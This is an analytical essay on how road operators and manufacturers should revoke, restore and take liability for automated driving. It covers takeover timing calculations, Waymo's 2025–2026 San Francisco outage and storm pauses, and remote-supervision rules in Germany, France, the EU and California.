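| Time given to the driver | Distance needed | Time left before the request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 350 m | 2 min 44 s |
| 30 seconds | 790 m | 2 min 24 s |
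| 60 seconds | 1,460 m | 1 min 54 s |

A car three minutes from an accident can drive itself for nearly two more minutes and still give its driver a full minute to take over. It should use those two minutes to warn the driver of what is coming, because somebody who is asleep or using a laptop needs more than a sudden alarm. There is less time if a queue is growing back from the accident towards the car.

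A fire engine is a harder case because Volvo revoked AD mode on the segment where the car already was. In free-flowing traffic the driver has time, because a fire engine at 90 km/h takes three minutes to close a gap of 500 metres on a car at 80 km/h. If the car is in a queue moving at 20 km/h, a fire engine at 60 km/h closes the same gap in 45 seconds, and its last reported position may already be more than 20 seconds old.

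Swedish emergency services and officials doubted that drivers would react in time or understand the situation. For the fire-engine project, researchers interviewed staff at SOS Alarm, national agencies and the emergency services in Halmstad, among others, and held workshops with fire crews in Gothenburg and Mölndal. According to Drive Sweden, participants liked the idea of the car handing control to a person but worried that people who rarely drive would lose the skill.

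Their accounts of ordinary drivers make their doubts more convincing. Drivers often notice a fire engine too late, especially if it comes from behind while they are using a phone or listening to the radio. Some brake hard or move the wrong way, and when some go left and others go right, the engine can't get through. Those drivers were already driving, while someone who was reading a moment ago would have to make way with less preparation. Volvo revoked AD mode to get round the problem that its cars kept to their lane, but the person who then had to move the car out of the way might do no better.

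A clear instruction, such as "fire engine behind you, keep right", would probably help. Volvo's cloud could not have given the driver much detail, because its only information was that the engine was on the segment. Without data on drivers' responses, the participants' doubts remain an informed opinion.

### Many takeovers at once

When an operator revokes AD mode for one car, there is one driver who might fail to respond. Closing a segment involves everyone on it and on the road leading to it, which came to about 15 drivers in the earlier example with 200 cars an hour. If each driver independently fails to respond in time with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* cars makes a safe stop is:

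1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If one driver in 50 fails to respond, the chance that at least one car makes a safe stop is 2 per cent for a single car, 26 per cent for 15 cars and 82 per cent for the 85 cars on the whole 34-kilometre route. A takeover that is safe enough for one car may therefore be too risky for a whole road. The average response time is of little use here, because the cars that stop are those whose drivers respond most slowly. If the message is confusing, the failures won't be independent, and many drivers may hesitate together.

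Drivers who take over at the same moment can also get in each other's way, because they may slow down or drift a little while they work out what is happening. With 2.5 of the company's cars per kilometre, spaced at random, the chance that the next one ahead is within 100 metres is 22 per cent. With ten times as many, it is 92 per cent. This problem would hardly ever show up in a small test fleet but would occur at nearly every closure with a popular car.

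The cars can spread out the takeover requests if each one issues its request at a fixed distance before the closed segment. With 200 cars an hour, one driver then takes over every 18 seconds on average, instead of 15 drivers within a few seconds. When two cars are close together, the software could prompt the second driver a few hundred metres earlier, and that driver would lose only some seconds of AD mode.

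However, the takeovers now all happen at the same place. If one driver in 50 does not respond, about four cars an hour will stop there, and each will be a hazard for the traffic behind it. The manufacturer should choose a place with a hard shoulder or just before an exit, and keep the request well away from tunnels and narrow bridges. It could also vary the place from car to car, so that a second car is less likely to stop behind the first. These calculations leave out other drivers, who may brake or change lanes when a car in front behaves oddly, so a manufacturer would need traffic simulations or trials to choose the distances.

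### Closing at once or letting cars finish

An operator who closes a segment to automated driving also has to decide what happens to the cars already on it. In an immediate closure, they all hand over to their drivers. In a gradual closure, they finish the segment in AD mode, but no more cars may enter in that mode. At 80 km/h, a two-kilometre segment empties in 90 seconds, and the average car on it needs 45 seconds to leave.

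A gradual closure suits a hazard that has not arrived yet. If heavy rain is due in 20 minutes, nobody on the segment needs to take over. A gradual closure is the wrong choice for a wreck on the road, since some of the cars still finishing the segment will drive straight to it.

But after an accident, an immediate closure is also no help to some of the cars on the segment. If the wreck is halfway along, about half of the five cars there have already passed it, and their drivers would take over unnecessarily. About one more car is probably within 350 metres of the wreck, too close for a ten-second takeover request followed by a gentle stop, so it has to rely on its own sensors whatever the operator does. Revocation mainly helps the cars further back, so the best closure depends on where each car is.

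| Event | Cars on the segment | Cars approaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Accident at a known place | Those that have not reached it hand over; the rest carry on | Hand over before the segment |
| Accident somewhere on the segment | All hand over | Hand over before the segment |
| Heavy rain due in 20 minutes | Finish in AD mode | Hand over before the segment once the closure begins |
| Fire engine coming from behind | Those ahead of it hand over, the nearest first | Stay out of AD mode on the segment until the last engine has passed |

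The first row needs an accurate location, which traffic centres often lack.

### Hundreds of cars asking at once

When a car with no driver on board is not allowed to continue, it has to solve the problem itself or wait for help. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 PM.

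The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution when it first deployed its cars, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, so most crossings evidently went well. But the requests came in a burst, and the assistants fell behind.

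The city's side of the story is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the two filings give this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights fail; Waymo's cars have few problems |
| 2:20 PM | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| 3 PM | Waymo begins calling cars back because some of its own sites have lost power |
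| 5 PM | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number |
| 5:14 PM | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the recall of its cars |
| 6 to 8 PM | The city's incident reports about driverless cars reach their peak |

Between noon and 11 PM, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area. In more than 96 per cent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff had to fetch the car in the rest, up to 64 cases according to the city. The total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates how often cars were waiting for an answer. Still, a car that waits at a junction adds to the jam, which makes other cars more likely to stop.

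Reports peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. The city counted 42 incidents between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Some people may have reported cars that had stopped long before 5:55. Even so, suspending rides prevents new trips but doesn't move a car that is already stuck. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to its depots in waves, but a car in the middle of a junction had to clear the junction first.

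Dispatchers trying to get those cars moved had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for emergency crews 31 times between about 3 and 8 PM, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo said at a later hearing that the surge that had delayed its remote assistants also slowed answers on the hotline. So the hotline failed at the same time as the remote assistance it was meant to back up. There had been an earlier warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response.

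Telling Waymo's fleet to stay away from a fire did not clear the road for one fire crew. The city sent "avoid the area" messages about the fire, near Grant Avenue, at 5:32 and 5:37 PM, but a Waymo car was fully blocking the street when a dispatcher called at 5:43. Ten minutes later, a dispatcher was still on hold. California now gives manufacturers two minutes to direct their fleets out of an emergency area, but that rule would not by itself have moved this car. When a car blocks their way, firefighters first try hand signals, then the car's external speaker, and finally drive it away themselves if the company releases it to them. Waymo knew of two cases that day in which emergency crews moved its cars, and the city had records of at least four.

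Waymo decided to suspend rides, but it did so under pressure. Mayor Daniel Lurie later said he had called the company to ask it to "get the cars off the road immediately", according to Mass Transit's *CA*. Whether he called before or after 5:55 PM matters for judging how well Waymo monitored its fleet, and his account suggests the city noticed the trouble first.

Waymo has since added an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights. Its staff can also mark a whole region as having lost power, so that cars there send fewer requests. This replaces hundreds of requests with one decision, much as closing a whole road does, and would probably have prevented much of the backlog. But one mistake now affects every car in the region. If power returns to half the area and nobody updates the mark, cars may approach working traffic lights while still set to expect dark ones.

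### Two storms in November 2026

Eleven months later, on the morning of Wednesday 18 November, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. At about 10:20 AM, a Waymo car stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manhole covers and blocked one of the few lanes still usable. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) also describes a passenger who had spent an hour and a half trying to get from North Beach to Mission Bay. The car had pulled over more than ten times, and the passenger could no longer reach support.

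*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams, and The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) lists a second disabled car at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Human drivers also got into trouble, and firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater at about 10:35.

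The car on Oak Street stopped in front of the water and so avoided the mistake that had led to Waymo's recall in the spring. The stop protected the car but was bad for everyone behind it, and a human driver could have driven on through the shallow lane or turned round. On the passenger's trip, each decision to pull over may have been reasonable for the street ahead, but somebody looking at the whole route would probably have refused the trip or ended it early. The regulator's freeway ban may also have left the cars with fewer ways round the water.

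Waymo told riders shortly after 11 AM that it had paused the service. It said it had tracked the storm for hours and scaled back before stopping altogether, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). The company therefore knew about the storm well before the cars stalled, but it still had cars on flooded streets 40 minutes before the pause. It may not have known which streets would flood. News reports do not describe how Waymo returned the cars already on the road to its depots.

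Clearing a fleet takes longer than the announcement suggests. If the longest ride lasts 45 minutes and the drive back to the depot takes another 30, the company has to accept its last ride 75 minutes before the streets flood. On those figures, Waymo would have had to stop accepting rides at about 9:05 to have every car off Oak Street by 10:20. Waymo says it reduced its fleet earlier, which lowers the number of cars that can get stuck but doesn't help the passengers in the remaining cars.

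The following Sunday, Waymo announced that it would pause its Bay Area service at 4 AM on Monday 23 November, citing predicted storms, exceptionally high tides and official safety warnings. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had decided "proactively". In *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026), the mayor says that Waymo "has agreed to pause", which sounds more like the answer to a request. Both accounts can be true, and in either case the company stopped its own service after at least some contact with the city. Few people need a taxi at 4 AM, so most cars were presumably already parked or could get back to a depot on dry streets.

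This precaution suspended Waymo's service for at least a day. The highest tides were forecast for Tuesday and Wednesday, and the mayor advised residents to "use Monday to get your errands and holiday travel done", but Waymo was unavailable that Monday. No end to the pause had been announced (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

On 25 December 2025, five days after the power cut, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. Yet in May 2026 it stopped in Atlanta only after a car was stuck in floodwater, so it has not moved steadily towards earlier pauses.

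| Date and place | What prompted the pause | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2025, San Francisco | A surge in requests for help | About 55 minutes after the surge began |
| 25 December 2025, Bay Area | An official flash flood warning | The day of the warning |
| May 2026, Atlanta | A flooded road and a stranded car | After the car got stuck |
| 18 November 2026, Bay Area | A storm that Waymo was tracking | About 40 minutes after a car blocked Oak Street |
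| 23 November 2026, Bay Area | Forecasts, tides and official advice | Announced the day before |

Both early pauses followed a public warning. In the other three cases, Waymo relied more on its own judgement of conditions and stopped when cars were already in trouble. Five cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest a simple safeguard. An official flood warning could start the closure automatically, and staff would then need a reason to keep the cars running.

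### Opening the road again

After a road reopens to automated driving, drivers can switch AD mode back on when it suits them. This avoids the rush that revocation causes, when every driver has to act. The harder part of reopening is making sure that the road is fit for automated driving.

After an accident, the operator needs to know whether anyone is still on the road, as well as whether the lanes are clear. Fire crews told the Gothenburg researchers that removing wrecked vehicles often takes a long time, and that crews are in most danger when they get out of their vehicles while passing drivers film the scene. Others asked whether automated cars would recognise the hand gestures that crews use to direct traffic. Until a manufacturer can show that its cars do, a segment should stay closed to AD mode while anyone is standing on the road, even if traffic is moving in one lane.

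A driverless service needs to meet more conditions before it resumes. Waymo's notice on 18 November gave two conditions for its return, that road conditions improve and that "the forecast is clear". The forecast condition is stricter than a car with a driver would need, because that car has to be safe only until the person takes over. A driverless taxi has to finish the ride and get back to a depot.

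| To confirm | Car with a driver | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard has gone | On the segment | On the route and the likely detours |
| The weather will hold | Until the car leaves the segment | Until the car is back at a depot |
| Stopped cars | Out of the traffic | Back at a depot, with an inspection for water damage |
| People who can help | The driver is ready | Remote assistants have no backlog and the hotline answers |

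The last row is easy to forget because traffic can clear before the control centre has caught up. If a company puts its cars back on the road while assistants are still working through old requests, the next few requests will wait as long as the last ones did, and the cars will block the same junctions.

An area can reopen in stages. According to Fortune (2025), Waymo resumed its service on Sunday afternoon, the day after the power cut, and the utility was still reconnecting thousands of customers on Monday. The service excluded places that still had no electricity. Waiting until every customer was reconnected would have delayed it by at least another day. Reopening in stages works after a power cut because the utility knows which streets it has reconnected. Floodwater is harder to map, and a street that has drained may still have mud or a missing manhole cover.

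Each driver loses little if a motorway segment reopens to automated driving too late. If a two-kilometre segment stays closed for an hour longer than necessary, 200 drivers each steer for 90 seconds that they could have spent reading, or five hours in total. If it reopens too early, those drivers may have to take over a second time within a few minutes.

A delay in resuming service is more expensive for a taxi company. Waymo's cars make tens of thousands of paid trips a day in California, and when they stay in the depot, many of those passengers travel with human drivers on the same wet roads. If the cars are safer than those drivers in ordinary rain, a pause that outlasts the flooding loses the company money and leaves those passengers somewhat less safe.

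The company could shorten the wait by sending out a few empty cars first, in daylight and on streets where staff can fetch them quickly. If the cars need help no more often than on a normal day, the company can start taking passengers in that area. An empty car can still block an ambulance, so the first ones should keep away from hospitals and fire stations.

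## Who may allow or forbid automated driving, and who answers for a mistake?

In the Gothenburg prototype, central traffic control gave advice, but Volvo Cars decided whether to allow automated driving, because Volvo was to be responsible for its cars in AD mode. This gives the party that has to pay for a crash the power to prevent it. If a public centre decided instead, it could keep a risky road open to automated driving and leave Volvo to pay for any crash.

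The arrangement works less well for harm for which nobody holds the manufacturer liable. If a stopped robotaxi delays a thousand commuters by ten minutes, hardly any of them will sue, so the manufacturer has less reason to avoid delays than crashes. Public officials therefore need some power to give their own orders. The manufacturer also depends on other organisations for news of an accident ahead, and they may fail to provide it.

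### When advice is late, wrong or ignored

Suppose an accident happens at 14:00, and one approaching driver can take over in time only if the operator revokes AD mode by 14:08.

| Time | What happens | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Two cars crash | |
| 14:04:10 | A caller tells the road authority | 4 min 10 s |
| 14:06:00 | The authority publishes the event | 1 min 50 s |
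| 14:07:20 | Central traffic control sends AD advice | 1 min 20 s |
| 14:08:40 | The manufacturer's operator revokes AD mode | 1 min 20 s |

Suppose permission for automated driving is revoked 40 seconds too late. The road authority, the central operator and the manufacturer's operator could each have prevented this by being 40 seconds faster, so this alone does not settle who was at fault. Agreed time limits would help, because without them it is hard to show that either operator was late. If each operator had one minute to decide and both took 20 seconds too long, they would share the blame, because the revocation would have come just in time if both had kept to the limit.

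An injured person should not have to work out who was late. It would be simpler for them to claim the full amount from the manufacturer or its insurer, which could then recover a share from whoever was late. Time limits would fit well in the agreements on data quality that Kulmala and colleagues propose between road operators and developers.

Wrong advice is most dangerous when it leads the manufacturer to reopen a segment too early. But Volvo's operator also saw the traffic events directly. If the screen still showed a blocked lane when central traffic control advised that the segment was clear, Volvo could hardly put all the blame on traffic control.

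An operator can be right to ignore central traffic control's advice, for instance when the only cars approaching a coned-off lane are new models that merge well. But ignoring advice looks bad after a crash, so an operator who fears blame may follow every recommendation. Central traffic control would then be making the decisions while Volvo was responsible for them. Volvo can avoid this by deciding in advance which events each model can handle. An operator who leaves a segment open can then cite that rule, and Volvo is responsible for it.

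### Who should run and pay for the shared centre?

The Gothenburg partners favoured a public-private partnership, with the first investment from Trafikverket, the road authority, and user charges later. The likely cost per car supports starting with public money. If the centre cost SEK 12 million a year, about as much as the grant for the whole 2017 project, the annual cost per car would be SEK 120,000 with the 100 cars that Volvo first planned for Drive Me, and SEK 1,200 with 10,000 cars. Without public money, the first manufacturer to join would pay far more than the service was worth to it, and later ones would benefit from its investment.

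Trafikverket could also run the centre, since it already publishes the traffic events. But it would then judge whether its own reports were late, and manufacturers might hesitate to tell a public authority about every safe stop. A private contractor would be more independent of the road authority, though a small software company may struggle to insure itself against a motorway pile-up.

The contract would also affect the centre's advice. A centre that had to pay for every missed hazard, but not for needless closures, would recommend closing segments on the slightest suspicion. If it never had to pay, it would have less reason to staff the night shift properly. A reasonable compromise would make the centre liable, up to a fixed sum, for failing to meet agreed standards of speed and completeness, and leave the manufacturer responsible for the decision.

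### What may a person at a distance approve?

Germany regulates this person's job in detail. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the official text of the Road Traffic Act with amendments up to May 2026, provides for a "Technical Supervision" of vehicles that need no driver. Despite the name, this is an individual human being, who can release manoeuvres and deactivate the automated driving. If a lorry blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid line, the procedure is as follows:

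1. The vehicle goes to a minimal risk condition, because it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule.
2. It proposes a manoeuvre and sends the Technical Supervision the data needed to judge it.
3. The Technical Supervision assesses the proposal, and must release it if the data are good enough and the manoeuvre does not endanger road safety.
4. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre by itself.

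In other situations that the vehicle cannot handle, the Technical Supervision may specify a manoeuvre. The vehicle must check the manoeuvre and stop safely instead if it would endanger anyone. This protects people from an operator's mistake, but it might not have helped with the school bus in Austin. The assistant there wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were off, and a check that relies on that information may not detect any danger in driving past.

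The Technical Supervision does not replace the driver and need not watch the vehicle constantly, according to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024). The vehicle must signal when it needs a decision.

The Act's rules on deactivation are poorly suited to live approval. The Act allows the Technical Supervision to deactivate automated driving at any time, but expressly requires it to do so only when the vehicle signals the need. An operator who hears about an accident that the vehicle cannot detect may therefore deactivate automated driving but has no express duty to do so, although a court might derive one from a general duty of care. Deactivation also makes the vehicle stop in the safest place it can find, with its hazard lights on. Deactivating every driverless car on a motorway segment would leave stationary cars along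 it, so an operator would do better to reroute them.

Germany also assigns the work differently from the Gothenburg partners. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, must make sure that somebody performs the Technical Supervision's tasks, and the manufacturer must offer training for those tasks. Keepers must take out additional liability insurance for the Technical Supervision (Library of Congress, 2021). A taxi company can manage all this, but a family with one car would have to pay somebody else to do it.

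Separate rules cover cars that need a driver on board. Whoever activates the system legally remains the driver, even while the car steers. The driver may look away from the road, but must take over at once when the system asks or when the conditions for using it obviously no longer hold. These rules do not require approval from a control centre. A carmaker could still require that approval as a precaution, but the person behind the wheel would legally remain the driver even if the carmaker promised to take responsibility.

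French law comes closer to live approval for automated transport systems on predefined routes or zones. The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) describes "remote intervention", in which an operator may activate or deactivate the system, give it instructions about a manoeuvre, or accept a manoeuvre the system proposes. The operator may also tell the navigation system to choose or change the route or the stops. The ministry gives a fire along the way as a possible reason to replan a trip.

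In France, the operator needs an authorisation and a driving licence for the vehicle's category. A decree of August 2022 distinguishes the operator from a supervisor, who is responsible for checking that staff follow the procedures. Under a document that the ministry presents as a non-binding guide to method, the system remains responsible for carrying out a manoeuvre it proposed and the operator accepted. This presumably describes how the work is divided rather than who is legally liable, because software can't pay damages and the guide isn't meant to be binding.

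The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, on type approval of fully automated vehicles, lets the manufacturer decide whether to have a remote operator. According to the ministry's description of the regulation, this operator may not drive the vehicle. After stopping in a minimal risk condition, the vehicle may continue only once its own checks, an on-board or remote operator, or a combination of these confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. A manufacturer can therefore design a vehicle that never needs remote approval. If the vehicle does rely on a remote operator, the approval authority has to examine what happens when that person makes a mistake, misunderstands the vehicle or is absent.

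Type approval alone does not allow a vehicle to drive on any road. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's November 2023 version of the German Act required a driverless vehicle to have a German operating permit. The current version also accepts EU type approval, but a German authority must still approve the area where the vehicle will run.

California has rules for remote decisions about routes, but only for heavy trucks. A driverless truck must keep to specified routes. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, if a closure forces the truck off its route, the remote assistant or remote driver must follow directions from emergency crews and traffic controllers. If the detour may be too low, narrow or weak for the truck, the manufacturer must make sure the truck can park legally while somebody checks. That person may not rely only on an ordinary commercial map that leaves out truck limits, and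 may choose another route for safety but not to save a delivery.

| Rules | What the person at a distance may do | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, no driver needed | Release or specify a manoeuvre; deactivate at any time | Release a proposed manoeuvre if it is safe and the data suffice; deactivate when the vehicle signals the need |
| Germany, driver on board | The rules give no remote role | The duty to take over falls on the driver |
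| France | Activate or deactivate; accept or change a manoeuvre; change the route | Hold an authorisation and the right driving licence |
| EU type approval | Confirm that a stopped vehicle can continue | Nothing, if the vehicle's own checks are enough |
| California, heavy trucks | Choose another route when safety requires it | Follow directions from emergency crews; use suitable maps |

The German, French and EU provisions all concern what one operator does with one vehicle or transport system. None deals with a manufacturer's operator who closes a road segment to hundreds of privately owned cars.

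### Orders from emergency officials

California's emergency geofencing law covers a whole fleet. In the text that FindLaw publishes, dispatchers, police officers and other emergency responders may order driverless vehicles to leave or avoid an area, but only in a sudden, unexpected emergency that needs immediate action. The official can identify the area by an address, a junction or coordinates, and must state how long the order will last, though an official can extend it later.

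The manufacturer must send the instruction to its fleet within two minutes, but the law sets no deadline for the cars to leave the area. A car approaching at 30 km/h can travel a kilometre in those two minutes and enter the area before its instruction arrives. A company that ignores an order can lose its permit, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

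This changes who should answer for a mistake. If an official closes the wrong street, it would be unfair to blame the manufacturer for obeying, although it should still answer for a car that leaves the area dangerously. The section does not settle who pays for the official's mistake. It also excludes vehicles with a human operator on board, so it would not apply to a private car like Volvo's with a driver in it.

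Companies objected that California's draft regulations went beyond the law. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department then changed its definition of the area that vehicles must avoid, so that how long they must avoid it depends on the emergency official, as in the law.

The law also requires manufacturers to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco power cut, one call to Waymo lasted 53 minutes. The person who answers must have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads", but nobody could have useful awareness of a fleet of hundreds. The department's regulations require awareness only of "the autonomous vehicle", presumably the one the call is about. This is more realistic, provided the operator can find that vehicle quickly. The operator must then be able to immobilise it, move it as the official directs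 or let the official move it.

### Closing every freeway to one fleet

The order that took Waymo off California's freeways applied to the fleet, regardless of the condition of any particular road. It took effect on 11 November 2026, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), said that repeated construction-zone incidents made Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". The attempt to pass a highway patrol traffic break also contributed.

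The department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents on 18 May. Potter reports that Waymo stopped its freeway rides that month and in June filed a recall report describing more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. It resumed the rides later in the year, and the problem came back. This history helps explain the severity of the second order.

The DMV's freeway ban applies to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

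California adopted new regulations in April, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026). The regulations let the department restrict a fleet by size, hours, area, type of road or weather, or require a test driver or support person in each vehicle. The department must normally give 30 days' notice, but can act immediately against an imminent hazard.

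The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. If Waymo received the order on 11 November, its deadline was 16 November, a day before the order became public. The department's director, or an employee the director appoints, conducts the hearing, so the company first has to argue its case before the body that restricted it. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. In Germany, too, a challenge to the withdrawal of a vehicle's operating permit or its approved area does not suspend the decision.

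A control centre might have prevented some of these incidents by closing the affected segments. But the quality level that the TM4CAD researchers recommended for about 2035 still allows centres to miss 2 per cent of road works. A fleet that passed 1,000 closures a year would meet 20 without a warning, so its cars would still have to recognise cones and barriers themselves. That is a good reason to ban the cars from every freeway until they improve. If nearly all the closures were at night, though, it might have been enough for the department to restrict Waymo's hours.

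An operator can reopen a segment once the wreck is cleared, but the regulations require Waymo to submit data on how it has corrected the problem in its cars. The department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied.

### What Sweden has still to decide

Nine years after the first Gothenburg demonstration, Sweden was still working out who should be responsible. Drive Sweden's *New reports pave the way for fully automated transport in Sweden* (2026) summarises two reports that the Swedish Transport Agency initiated. The research institutes RISE and VTI wrote the one on regulation. They conclude that Sweden needs its own rules on traffic, liability and use in addition to EU approval of vehicles. They also argue that legal liability, for example for breaking a traffic rule, must move from the human driver to "systems and legal entities".

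The second half of that phrase matters most, since only a person or a legal entity can pay a fine. Volvo's promise to take responsibility could not have been a complete answer, because a company can agree to pay for damage but cannot agree with its customers that the police will fine the company instead of the driver. Parliament or the responsible authority has to change that rule.

RISE and VTI consider unclear liability the greatest obstacle to business development and to bringing these vehicles to market in Sweden. The Gothenburg partners had the same worry about their shared centre in 2017. The other report, from a Drive Sweden-funded project, calls for national direction and coordination to replace scattered pilots. It aims to settle the basic national conditions by mid-2027 so that passenger and freight services can expand. If Sweden wants a shared centre for many manufacturers, that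 would be the time to decide who runs it and what it is liable for.

### What a decision log must hold

Liability rules help only if someone can reconstruct what happened. California requires a recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. In the accident at 14:00, the first report reached the road authority almost four minutes before the revocation had to arrive, so a recording of the last 30 seconds before a crash could miss every relevant decision.

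The German Act requires the keeper to store more data: the vehicle's position, speed and software version, the weather, the delay on the data connection, the times when automated driving was turned on and off, and the commands and information the vehicle received from outside. This duty applies in accidents and near-accidents, and when the Technical Supervision intervenes, the vehicle swerves or changes lanes unexpectedly, or operations are disrupted. People with a legal claim can request the data they need. Under the EU regulation, the vehicle's recorder must also store requests between the vehicle and the remote operator.

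These records mainly cover the vehicle. If an operator looks at a warning and decides to leave a segment open, the vehicle receives no command and has nothing to store. A record of messages also does not show whether the operator had a current report or one that was 50 minutes old. The control centre therefore needs its own log.

| Entry in the log | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Each report, with its source and the times when somebody observed it, published it and displayed it | Was the information late or old? |
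| What the operator's screen showed, including failed data feeds | Could the operator have known? |
| AD advice, its cause and the times of sending and receipt | Was the advice wrong, or did it arrive too late? |
| The decision and its time, even if it was to do nothing | Did the operator notice the warning and reject it? |
| The person or software rule that decided, and the reason | Was it a personal judgement or company policy? |
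| The segment's identifier and map version | Did both centres mean the same stretch of road? |
| When each car received the decision and what it did | Did the failure happen after the decision? |

The recorded times are useful only if the clocks agree. Suppose central traffic control's clock is 20 seconds slow in the earlier example. Its log then shows that it sent the advice at 14:07:00, just within its one-minute limit. The manufacturer's operator appears to have taken 100 seconds instead of 80 and gets all the blame. The centres should synchronise their clocks and record when each message is sent and received, so that they can find errors by comparing their logs.

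A log this detailed records where individual cars were, so it could undo the privacy arrangement between Volvo and central traffic control. The manufacturer can keep the location entries itself and give each message a number that also appears in the shared centre's log. After a crash, investigators could match the two logs for the relevant minutes without central traffic control holding a record of everybody's trips.
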